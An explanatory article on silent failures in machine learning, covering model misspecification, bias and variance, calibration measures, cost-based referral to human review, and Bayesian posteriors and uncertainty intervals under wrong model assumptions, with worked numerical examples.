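# Silent failures in machine learning: wrong model assumptions, systematic bias and misjudged uncertainty

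## What a silent failure is and how confidence is measured

A machine learning model is a program that derives its rule from examples instead of following one that somebody wrote down. For example, it can derive a rule for diagnosing skin lesions from thousands of photographs with known diagnoses. Most such models give a confidence with each answer ("malignant, 94%"), and people act on the answer if the confidence is high and check it again if it is low. A silent failure is a wrong answer given with high confidence, so the user has no reason to check it.

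*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) divides the system into a classifier, which gives the answer, and a confidence scoring function, which gives that answer a confidence score. A silent failure occurs when the classifier is wrong and the scoring function still gives its answer a high score. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier got an image from an unfamiliar clinic wrong. One scoring method gave the prediction a low score, so a cutoff would have caught the error, but another method gave the same prediction a high score. Whether an error is silent therefore depends partly on which scoring method is used.

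Whether a failure is silent also depends on the threshold for accepting a prediction. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a failure as silent when the prediction is wrong and its confidence score reaches that threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a wrong answer with a score of 94% is accepted, while one with a score of 70% goes to a human.

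Developers can reduce a classifier's errors or flag more of those that remain, though none of the confidence scores that Bungert and colleagues tested flagged errors reliably. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that accuracy and error detection should be evaluated together, because some scoring methods change how the classifier trains and so cause additional errors.

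Many things can produce a confident error, including a mislabelled photograph or a dirty lens, but three causes lie in the model itself. Its assumptions may keep it from fitting reality no matter what data it learns from, which statisticians call misspecification. Its errors may lean the same way every time it is retrained, which is bias. Its uncertainty estimate may be too small or measure the wrong thing. According to McGee's *Approaching Emergent Risks* (2024), a 2022 review by Zhang and colleagues divides the technical risks of AI systems into data-level risk, which comes from the data a model learns from, and model-level risk, which comes from the mechanics of the system itself. All three causes fit the model-level category.

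### Fitting a model, and missing

A simple model of house prices assumes that price rises with floor area in a straight line: price = a + b × area. The set of all straight lines is the model class, and the numbers a and b, which pick out one line, are the parameters. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest training loss, a single number that measures how badly the line fits the examples. The loss for prices is usually the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, while classifiers usually use a penalty that grows as the probability assigned to the right answer shrinks. A neural network works the same way, but with millions or billions of parameters instead of two.

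Training can only return a model from the class it searches. In *A View on Model Misspecification in Uncertainty Quantification*, Kato, Tax and Loog (2023) call a model misspecified when the true process lies outside that class. Even the best model in the class then differs from the truth, and infinite data would not close the gap. They give an example from driving, in which a lane forks and drivers in the training data go left or right. Suppose half pass two metres to the left of the centre and half two metres to the right. A model that assumes a single bell curve of positions has the lowest loss when the curve peaks at the average, which is the divider between the lanes. More recordings of good drivers would only make the estimate of that average more precise. Kato and colleagues hold that every model is misspecified to some degree, since every model simplifies, and that most practitioners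 ignore this.

Bias and variance are easiest to see with small numbers. Suppose that for one particular input the outcome is 8 or 12 with equal chance, so that the true average is 10. Someone trains the model again and again on fresh data, and it predicts 6 half the time and 8 the other half. With y for the outcome, f for the prediction and E for an average over outcomes and retrainings, the expected squared error splits like this:

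E[(y − f)²] = Var(y) + (E[f] − E[y])² + Var(f)

expected squared error = noise + squared bias + variance

The outcomes lie 2 away from their average, so the noise is 2² = 4. The predictions average 7, which is 3 too low, so the squared bias is 9. Each prediction lies 1 away from 7, so the variance is 1. These three terms add up to 14. The four equally likely pairings of outcome and prediction have squared errors of 4, 0, 36 and 16, which also average 14. The formula has no cross terms because the new outcome is independent of the training data and deviations from an average themselves average to zero.

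Comparing the retrained models would show only the variance. Their predictions are all too low, but they differ from their average by 1, which looks like modest uncertainty.

Misspecification often causes bias. A straight line fitted to curved data is too high in some places and too low in others every time it is retrained. But either problem can occur without the other. Many training methods deliberately pull parameters towards zero, which biases a model even when it can represent the true relationship. A model that assumes bell-shaped noise when the real noise has frequent extreme values may get the average right but give intervals that are far too narrow to cover the extremes.

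Bias in this sense is also different from unfairness between groups. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too low for everyone is biased but treats everyone the same. A model that scores patients too high at one hospital and too low at another, by the same amount and in equal numbers, has no bias on average, but it treats the two groups differently and is wrong about both. Unfairness can also come from variance, when a small group has so few training examples that the model's predictions for it change a lot with each retraining.

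### Chance and ignorance

The best forecast for a fair coin toss is a 50% chance of heads, and studying the coin can't improve it. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that the outcome itself is random. A bent coin that nobody has tossed yet also involves epistemic uncertainty, because its true chance of heads is unknown. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, likewise says that anyone who knew the exact probabilities for a case would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several outcomes remained possible. It adds that measuring something new can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, since two patients of similar age and weight may look quite different after a blood test.

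The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" became popular in machine learning after work by Gal and by Kendall and Gal in 2016 and 2017, according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). Researchers still disagree about what they mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a straight line fitted to curved data. One school calls the error aleatoric because no amount of data removes it while the model stays a line, while another calls it epistemic because a curve would remove it. The epistemic reading is more useful for silent failures, because the misfit reflects ignorance about the true process, and someone who attributes it to chance will not look for a better model. Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to tell apart in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two had rank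 correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so cases with a high value on one usually had a high value on the other.

More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. All the training cases come from region 0, where every label is a fair coin flip. In region 1, every label equals one hidden bit, 0 or 1, which data from region 0 never reveal. The uncertainty about a label in region 1 is one full bit, and all of it is epistemic because knowing the hidden bit would remove it. A single case from region 1 would reveal that bit, but a million more cases from region 0 would not reduce the uncertainty at all. The effect of new data therefore depends on where they come from, and a team that collects more from the same source may not reduce its epistemic uncertainty.

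### Where the number comes from

The most common confidence score is the largest softmax output. A classifier network first produces a raw score for each class. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the total of the exponentiated scores, so raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. These percentages must add up to 100% across the available classes. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a model that reads handwritten zip codes, which must still divide 100% among the ten digits when the mark on the page is a squashed bug.

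A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starts. Their average output is the prediction, and their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Rudner and Toner call these estimates fairly good in practice, but warn that all the members may give the same wrong answer. Kato and colleagues explain that misspecification makes this more likely, because the members all come from one model class and share its limits. Young proves that in certain training regimes the disagreement shrinks to zero while the real epistemic uncertainty does not change.

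Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of predictions from a single network. It switches off a random subset of the network's units, makes a prediction, and repeats this with different subsets. Jaeger and colleagues used 50 passes per image. The average over the passes is the final prediction, and the variation between them is the measure of uncertainty.

A Bayesian posterior assigns probability to each parameter setting in proportion to how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts the data. Suppose we assume that a coin has either a 50% or an 80% chance of heads, and consider both equally likely. After three heads, the posterior is about 20% on the first setting and 80% on the second, which gives a 74% chance of heads on the next toss. If the coin actually lands heads 30% of the time, the posterior still assigns all its probability to 50% and 80%, no matter how many tosses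 we observe. The exact calculation is infeasible for neural networks, so researchers approximate it, and Rudner and Toner note that the approximation removes any guarantee of accuracy.

### Judging the number

A score is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the retina scans assigned an 80% probability of disease, about eight in ten should turn out diseased. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of cases with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose 600 cases have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and 400 have 60% confidence and 65% accuracy. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

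Bungert and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated classifier, with an ECE of zero, can produce many silent failures. For example, suppose model A gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 cases and gets 900 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores contain no information about which 100 cases are wrong. Any threshold up to 90% accepts all 1,000 cases, and any higher threshold rejects them all.

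Model B also gets 900 right, but it gives 99% confidence to 800 cases (792 of them right) and 54% to the other 200 (108 right). It is just as well calibrated and much more useful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC of the confidence score | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| Silent failures at a 90% threshold | 100 | 8 |

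The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It measures only ranking, so a model that gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1 despite poor calibration. Jaeger and colleagues noticed that the usual 32-bit precision rounds many high softmax values to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them and damages the ranking. For a large image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this cut the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86.

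The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one (versions for many classes add this up over the classes). A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident errors raise the score most. The score is a decent overall measure, but it combines calibration with ranking, so it is a poor way to tell which of the two is at fault.

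According to Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025), calibration controls average probabilities but not individual ones. They split the expected loss into a calibration part, an irreducible part and a "grouping loss", which is the variation in true probabilities among cases that share one stated probability. If model B's probabilities are the true ones, then model A groups cases at 99% with cases at 54%, and the variance within that group is 0.032, exactly the difference between the two models' Brier scores before rounding. Recalibrating model A cannot reduce this variance because the model is already calibrated. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) calls the grouping and irreducible parts together "refinement error", and suggests that calibration gets most of the attention partly because refinement is little known.

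A model that predicts a quantity can also give an interval for it. The natural way to check such intervals is to measure their coverage, the share of true values that fall inside them. If 95% intervals contain only 80 of 100 true values, they are too narrow. Conformal prediction, which builds intervals from past errors, can guarantee coverage on average as long as new data resemble the old. But an average can hide poor coverage on hard cases. If the intervals cover 100% of the easiest four fifths of cases and 75% of the hardest fifth, overall coverage is still 95%.

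In the risk-coverage curve, "coverage" instead means the share of cases that the model handles itself. The curve shows how the error rate among these cases changes as the least confident ones are handed over step by step. Model B's error rate falls from 10% when it handles every case to 1% when it handles 800, while model A's never falls.

Jaeger and colleagues proposed the area under this curve as the main measure, since it reflects both how many errors a model makes and how well the score picks them out. Two years later Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger, criticized it because a few errors at the top of the ranking dominate the area. When only ten cases remain and one is wrong, for example, the curve shows an error rate of 10%. They instead divide the accepted errors by the total number of cases, so that one error counts as 0.1% in a set of 1,000. This changed the order of the scoring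 methods on five of their six data sets, so rankings of confidence scores by the older measure deserve some caution.

### Confidence as an alarm

This matters because somebody has to decide which cases a human should check. Suppose an error costs 100, a check costs 5, and the checker is always right. Acting on a prediction with error chance r costs 100 × r on average, so checking costs less whenever r exceeds 5%. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, state the general rule that a case should be referred when its error probability exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. The idea goes back to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule in terms of confidence, and with the costs above, the rule refers every case where confidence is 95% or below.

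Without checks, the 100 errors of either model cost 10,000. Model A's stated chance of error is 10% for every case, so the rule refers all 1,000 cases, which costs 5,000. With model B, the rule accepts the 800 confident cases, where 8 errors cost 800, and refers the other 200, which costs 1,000. The total is 1,800, and almost all of the saving over model A comes from ranking.

Human reviewers make mistakes, but some frameworks leave this out. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for example, explicitly assumes both perfect reviewers and calibrated probabilities. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, assumes that human review can be wrong and has a cost, and Yu and colleagues add the expected cost of the reviewer's errors to the cost of a check. If the reviewer is wrong 3% of the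 time, a check costs 5 + 3 = 8 on average, which raises the threshold from 5% to 8%.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Yu and colleagues study a model that predicts when the Columbia River gets too warm for salmon. They assign a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. A prediction of "safe" then needs review if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" only if that chance is above 33%. The 1% threshold leaves very little room for error in the estimated chance. A separate estimator, trained to predict the model's errors, ranked them slightly better than plain confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But it led to a higher penalty per day, 0.567 against 0.416, because it sent 44% of days to review, while Chow's rule sent 31%.

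The rule treats the stated chance of error as correct. Suppose a model assigns a 2% chance of error to a group of cases where the true chance is 20%. Acting on them appears to cost 2 per case, less than the 5 for a check, so the system refers none of them. The real cost is 20 per case. Over 1,000 such cases, the system makes 200 errors costing 20,000 without raising an alarm, when 5,000 worth of checks would have caught them all. Ranking the cases correctly would not prevent this. If a model estimates every risk at a tenth of its true value, it ranks the cases perfectly, but the system still refers only those with a true risk above 50%.

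Jaeger and colleagues recommend avoiding this problem by disregarding what the confidence scores are supposed to mean and choosing the threshold on past cases with known answers, so that the error rate among accepted cases stays acceptable. In their test, this worked well on new images of the same kind, but the error rate began to exceed the promised limit when they corrupted the images.

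## Proofs about what a model learns when its assumptions are wrong

Training returns a model even when every model in the class is wrong. Statisticians have proved which model it returns in large samples, and how tightly the Bayesian posterior concentrates around that model as data accumulate.

### The closest wrong model

The coin from the previous section lands heads 30% of the time. Suppose a model allows only two settings, a 50% or an 80% chance of heads, and 20 tosses give 6 heads and 14 tails. The 50% setting gives that exact sequence a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. The 80% setting gives it 0.8⁶ × 0.2¹⁴, or about 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a model, picks the setting that makes the observed data most probable. Here it picks 50%, which makes the data about 22,000 times as probable as 80% does.

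Most neural network training is also maximum likelihood. Training a classifier usually means minimising the total negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the right answers, which is equivalent to maximising the probability of the data. Minimising squared error is also equivalent to this if the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a fixed variance.

With many observations, the average log-probability per observation settles at its expected value under the true process. Maximum likelihood therefore ends up at the setting with the highest expected log-probability. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a setting falls short of the truth on this scale:

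KL(p₀, p_θ) = E[log p₀(x) − log p_θ(x)]

In this formula, p₀(x) is the true probability of outcome x, p_θ(x) is its probability under setting θ, and E is the average over outcomes from the true process. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Since the first term does not depend on θ, the setting with the highest expected log-probability also has the smallest divergence. For the coin, the divergence is 0.08 at the 50% setting and 0.58 at the 80% setting, so 50% is the closest member of the class.

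The closest member in this sense may not be the one a user would choose. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the divergence heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something that happens. In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) warns that a few outliers can therefore change the result a lot. Suppose 99% of a sensor's readings scatter around 0 with variance 1, and the other 1% are glitches that read 100. Among normal distributions with variance 1, the closest to this process has mean 1, although only about a sixth of the readings are above 1.

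### How the posterior closes in on it

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two settings by the ratio of the probabilities they give the data. In the coin example, each toss adds 0.5 on average, the difference between the two divergences, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 50%. Those odds therefore grow roughly like e^(0.5n) after n tosses. If the two settings start out equally likely, the 20 tosses above put more than 99.99% of the posterior on a fair coin, although the real coin is not fair.

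With enough data, the posterior collapses onto the closest member of the model family despite the prior. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) explains why by writing the posterior as the distribution that minimises the average loss on the data plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The penalty is divided by n, the number of observations, so it vanishes as n grows. Jewson considers a wrong model somewhat more troublesome than a wrong prior, at least when the number of parameters is fixed, because more data reduces the prior's influence but generally does not correct the model.

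Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the basic result that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up within a set of points that may contain more than one member, and need not settle on any of them. This can happen when several members are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair but the model allows only 30% or 70% heads. Each head multiplies the odds for 70% by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 10,000 tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes the odds more than 10³⁶ to 1 for one setting or the other. Two people who each toss the coin 10,000 times will both be practically certain, but about half the time they will disagree, and they could then discover the problem by comparing results. Comparing results doesn't help when a single member is closest, because everyone's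 posterior converges on the same wrong answer.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that the posterior can also concentrate near the member of the model closest to the true distribution when the model has infinitely many parameters, as in a regression where the unknown is a whole curve. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, proved the same for variational Bayes, a common method that reduces computation by replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution. This approximate posterior centres on the same point as the exact one.

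Whether this is a flaw in Bayes' rule depends on the question. The posterior measures uncertainty about which member of the class fits best, and more data settles that. McLatchie and colleagues argue that scientists usually want to know whether any member can explain the data. They mention the muon, a particle whose magnetic behaviour the standard theory of particle physics fails to predict. More measurements that the theory cannot explain would narrow a posterior over its parameters, but they do not make physicists more confident in its predictions.

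### Intervals with the wrong width

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated data sets. The two agree in large samples if the model is right and reasonably smooth, a result known as the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. This theorem is the main reason for trusting a 95% credible interval to contain the true value 95% of the time.

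*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) extends the theorem to wrong models. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, but its width is generally wrong.

To see why, let θ* be the closest member and consider the log-probability of one observation as a function of θ. Two of its properties matter. V is its average curvature at θ*, meaning minus the expected second derivative, and J is the variance of its slope there. In large samples:

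posterior variance ≈ 1 / (nV)

variance of the estimate over repeated data sets ≈ J / (nV²)

The second line follows because maximum likelihood picks the value of θ at which the slopes of all n observations add up to zero. At θ*, the sum of the slopes averages zero over repeated data sets but has variance nJ. Moving θ by a small amount d changes the sum by about nV × d. The estimate is then about (sum of slopes at θ*)/(nV) away from θ*, and the variance of that distance is nJ/(nV)², or J/(nV²). With several parameters, V and J become matrices and the formula becomes V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n. Statisticians call it the sandwich because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹.

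If the model is right, J equals V, so the two variances are the same. If the model is wrong, the variances usually differ, and Bayes' rule uses only the curvature.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. The model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean θ, but the data come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 4. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of an observation x is −(x − θ)²/2, so its slope is x − θ and its second derivative is −1. The closest member of the model has θ* = μ, so the model gets the mean right. V is 1, and J is the variance of x, which is 4.

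With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal distribution around the sample mean with variance 1/n, so the 95% credible interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96/√n. But the sample mean's actual standard deviation is 2/√n. The interval therefore contains μ only if the sample mean lands within 1.96/2 = 0.98 standard deviations of μ, which happens 67% of the time at any sample size because √n cancels out.

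| Observations | Half-width of the 95% interval | True standard deviation of the sample mean | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.392 | 0.400 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.200 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.0200 | 67% |

Increasing the sample from 25 to 10,000 observations makes the interval 20 times narrower, but it misses the mean just as often.

Prediction intervals have the same problem. The interval for a new observation must allow for both the noise and the uncertainty about the mean, so its half-width is 1.96 × √(1 + 1/n). The prediction error actually has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 + 1/n). The half-width is therefore again 0.98 standard deviations, and the coverage is again 67%. This failure is more serious in practice. With 10,000 observations, the estimated mean is so close to μ that it hardly matters if its interval misses μ, but a third of new observations still fall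 outside an interval that should miss only one in twenty. The discrepancy is proportionally larger for extreme values. Under the model, about 0.3% of new observations should be more than 3 away from the mean, but the actual figure is 13%.

A wrong model can make an interval far too wide as well as far too narrow. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's general version of this example, the data can have any variance. If the variance is 100, the interval contains the true mean 16% of the time, and if it is 0.25, the interval contains it 99.99% of the time.

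In this example the data would reveal the problem, because the observations have a variance of about 4, not the assumed 1. Using the estimated variance in the sandwich formula gives an interval that contains the true mean about 95% of the time in large samples. According to *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022), the sandwich variance is also the lowest that an unbiased estimator of the closest parameter can have when the true process is unknown. A posterior with a smaller variance therefore implies more precision than any such estimator can achieve. Researchers have also proposed tempered posteriors, which give the data less weight, and prediction-oriented posteriors, which evaluate parameters by their combined predictions.

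### A straight line through a sine curve

The sandwich gives the right uncertainty about the closest member of the class. That was enough for the mean of the normal distribution, because the closest member had the right mean, but it is not enough if the closest member makes bad predictions.

White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, generated data from a sine curve with normal noise of standard deviation 0.4. They fitted a straight line by Bayes' rule, using the correct noise level, and plotted the 95% band for the line at 15, 50 and 250 observations. The band narrowed steadily as observations were added, but it narrowed around a straight line, which fits the curve badly even when its slope is known precisely.

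Some rough numbers help to show the size of the problem. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2π, one full wave. The closest line starts at a height of 0.95 and falls by 0.30 for each unit of x. At the top of the wave the curve has a height of 1 and the line a height of 0.48, so the line is 0.52 too low. With a flat prior, the band at that point looks like this:

| Observations | Half-width of the 95% band at the top of the wave | Error of the closest line there |
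|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 250 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

With 15 observations the error is about twice the half-width of the band, and with 250 it is about eight times.

An interval for new observations is wider because it includes the noise. With plenty of data, it extends 0.78 either side of the line. Its coverage is 95% in the middle of the wave, where the line crosses the curve, but about 74% at the top of the wave and 33% at the left-hand edge. The interval is practically the same width in all three places, so sorting predictions by their stated uncertainty would not help a user find the ones to check.

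A plot of the errors, however, would show the problem at once, because the points lie mostly above the line in one stretch and mostly below it in the next. White and colleagues name lopsided errors and poor coverage as signs of a wrong model. Both are found by comparing predictions with outcomes, and the width of the posterior would not have revealed either.

### Certainty far from the data

A model can also be confidently wrong about inputs unlike anything it was trained on, because its architecture determines how it extrapolates. The best-known proof concerns ReLU networks, a common type of neural network built from linear operations and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the raw score of every class is a linear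 function of the input.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's softmax confidence in one class approaches 100% as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, so a straight line outwards from the origin eventually stays in one region. From then on each class's raw score rises or falls at a constant rate, and the class with the fastest-rising score pulls further and further ahead of the others. The proof assumes that no region gives two classes exactly the same weights. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition unless its output is constant.

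A network can become more confident as its inputs move further from the training data. For example, a network with one input x and two classes might give raw scores of 2x and −x. The gap between the scores is 3x, so the confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−3x)). In this example, all the training inputs lie between −1 and 1. At x = 1, the edge of the training data, confidence is 95%. It rises to 99.8% at x = 2, and at x = 10 it differs from 100% by about one part in 10 trillion.

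Adjusting the scores afterwards does not help much. Temperature scaling, a popular calibration method, divides all raw scores by a constant before the softmax. A constant of 10 lowers the confidence at x = 10 to 95%, but at x = 100 it is nearly 100% again. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because the inputs that should be rejected, those with large x, get the highest confidence. Hein and colleagues concluded that the problem seems impossible to prevent without changing the architecture.

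Other architectures extrapolate differently. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each score is a sum of bump-shaped functions that are centred on the training examples and fade with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that far from all the examples, such a network gives every class nearly equal probability. With two classes, if the gap between their scores is 5e^(−d²), where d is the distance to the nearest example, confidence is 99.3% at d = 0 and 50.0% at d = 3. So confidence far from the data depends on the shape of the functions the designer chose, not on the training data.

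The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. The paper notes that the same technique can still, in principle, produce images that the network classifies with high confidence. Many other inputs have no such limits. For example, a lab value entered in micrograms instead of milligrams is a thousand times too large. The paper also tests training networks on random noise images alongside the real ones, with a penalty for confidence on the noise. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated sets of photographs, but it has no guarantee like the one for RBF networks. The paper calls finding such a guarantee a very important open problem.

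### Where the proofs stop

The theorems about posteriors describe what happens as the number of observations goes to infinity, and they require certain conditions. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* lists the conditions Kleijn and van der Vaart used for independent observations.

According to that 2019 paper, there must be a single closest member, and the log-probability must have nonzero curvature there in every direction. The log-probability must also be differentiable in the parameters and not change too abruptly, and statistical tests must be able to tell distant parameter values apart. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) removes the technical smoothness assumptions for models whose log-probability is concave in the parameters, meaning that it has no separate peaks. These models include logistic regression,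 a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes.

Deep networks generally do not meet these conditions. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights gives a different parameter setting that makes exactly the same predictions, so there is never a single closest setting. This particular tie does not affect the predictions, but it means that the posterior over the weights is not one bell curve and that the theorem does not give its width.

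*Bernstein - von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension* (2013) gives explicit error bounds for finite samples that allow for a wrong model. In a related bound that Bochkina reviews, the error is small if p³/n is small, where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. To meet this condition, n has to be much larger than 1,000 for a model with 10 parameters, and much larger than 10¹⁸, more than any data set contains, for a model with a million. The condition is sufficient, and the approximation may well be good with less data, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it is good for large networks.

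Outside these conditions, the posterior can fail to settle even on the closest member of the model family. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated ordinary linear regression with a model that assumed equal noise for every observation, when the real noise was uneven. As the sample grew, the posterior moved towards models with more and more parameters instead of settling on the best one. They show that the standard consistency theorems do not cover this case. Bochkina reanalysed a version with 100 observations and 40 candidate predictors, only four of which mattered, and attributes much of the problem to a prior that was too strong for so little data. That explanation suggests choosing a weaker prior, which is easy, rather than finding a correct noise model, which may be difficult.

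### Would a more flexible model escape?

One natural objection is that these results apply only to simple models, since a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function (the universal approximation theorem). If the model class contains the truth, or something very close to it, the posterior should converge on the closest member.

Replacing the straight line in the sine example with a ten-coefficient polynomial nearly eliminates the systematic error, but ten coefficients are harder to estimate than two. For models of this type, estimation adds an average squared error of (noise variance) × (number of coefficients)/n at the inputs in the data, while the line's systematic error adds 0.196. With White and colleagues' noise level (a standard deviation of 0.4) and 15 observations, the total is 0.22 for the line and 0.11 for the polynomial. If the standard deviation were 2,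 the line would be more accurate up to about 160 observations. Kato and colleagues describe the same trade-off for uncertainty, in which a larger class reduces misspecification but makes the best member harder to find.

The approximation theorem shows only that a good network exists. Training may not find it, and the network may need exponentially many units, more than any computer can handle. A developer with a fixed budget trains a network of a certain size for a certain time, which can produce only a much smaller class of models than the theorem covers.

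Regularisation can bias the result even when the model class contains the right answer. A Bayesian prior loses influence as data accumulate, but the penalty on large weights in neural network training usually has a fixed strength relative to the average loss, so its influence does not fade. Suppose the true mean is 10 and training minimises the average of (x − θ)²/2 plus a penalty of 0.1 × θ²/2. Even with unlimited data, the estimate is 10/1.1, or about 9.1. Every member of a deep ensemble trained this way would err in the same direction.

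Flexibility in one part of a model doesn't correct a wrong assumption in another. A network that predicts a mean may be able to fit any function, but if its 95% intervals assume noise with variance 1 and the real variance is 4, they will cover about 67% of new observations no matter how many layers it has. Classifiers don't have this problem, because a list of class probabilities can express any distribution over the classes.

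But both kinds of model usually assume that the training cases are independent, and using a more flexible function doesn't remove that assumption. Suppose a database contains every observation four times and nobody notices. A model with the correct variance of 1 then treats n independent observations as 4n, so its 95% interval for the mean is half as wide as it should be. The interval covers the true mean only 67% of the time, the same as if the model had assumed a quarter of the true variance.

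## Proofs about repairing the uncertainty of a wrong model

A developer who can't find a better model can keep the wrong one and correct its stated uncertainty. Tempering does this by giving the data less weight. A prediction-oriented posterior scores parameter settings by their combined prediction, and conformal prediction builds intervals from the model's past errors. Each method has proofs, but the proofs guarantee different things.

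A normal distribution example shows the differences. The model assumes variance 1 but the data have variance 4, so the 95% intervals for the mean and for a new observation both have 67% coverage.

### Giving the data less weight

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each parameter setting, to a power w:

tempered posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × p(data | θ)^w

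The sign ∝ means "proportional to". With w = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 it gives the prior. With w = 1/4, four observations count as much as one does under Bayes' rule. Statisticians call w the learning rate, but it is unrelated to the step size of the same name in neural network training.

With a flat prior, the tempered posterior for the mean has variance 1/(wn), where n is the number of observations. Setting w = 1/4 makes this equal to the sample mean's real variance of 4/n, which restores coverage for the mean to 95%.

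Tempering barely improves the interval for a new observation. The predictive variance is the model's assumed noise plus the uncertainty about the mean, or 1 + 4/n, and tempering changes only the second term. The real prediction error has variance 4 + 4/n.

| Observations | Mean, w = 1 | Mean, w = 1/4 | New observation, w = 1 | New observation, w = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 95% | 67% | 73% |
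| 100 | 67% | 95% | 67% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 95% | 67% | 67% |

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that, as a tempered posterior concentrates, its predictions approach those of the single best-fitting parameter setting. This setting is the same for every power w in a fixed positive range, so if it gives intervals of the wrong width, changing w within that range does not correct them in the limit.

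In small samples, w can still affect predictions. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it five times. There is a 1% chance that all five tosses land tails, in which case the best-fitting setting gives heads a probability of zero. A posterior that keeps some influence from the prior avoids this.

One could also shrink w as the data grow. With w = 1/(3n), the posterior for the mean always has variance 3, so the variance for a new observation is 3 + 1 = 4, nearly the right value. But the 95% interval for the mean then extends 3.4 either side of the sample mean, however many observations there are. Another option, which the paper credits to Wu and Martin, is to temper the model's own predictions as well. This repairs both intervals neatly because the model's only error is its variance, and raising a normal density with variance 1 to the power 1/4 and rescaling it gives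 a normal density with variance 4.

### Choosing w

In the example, we know that the right w is 1/4 because we know the true variance. An analyst has to estimate w from the data. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares four methods for doing this.

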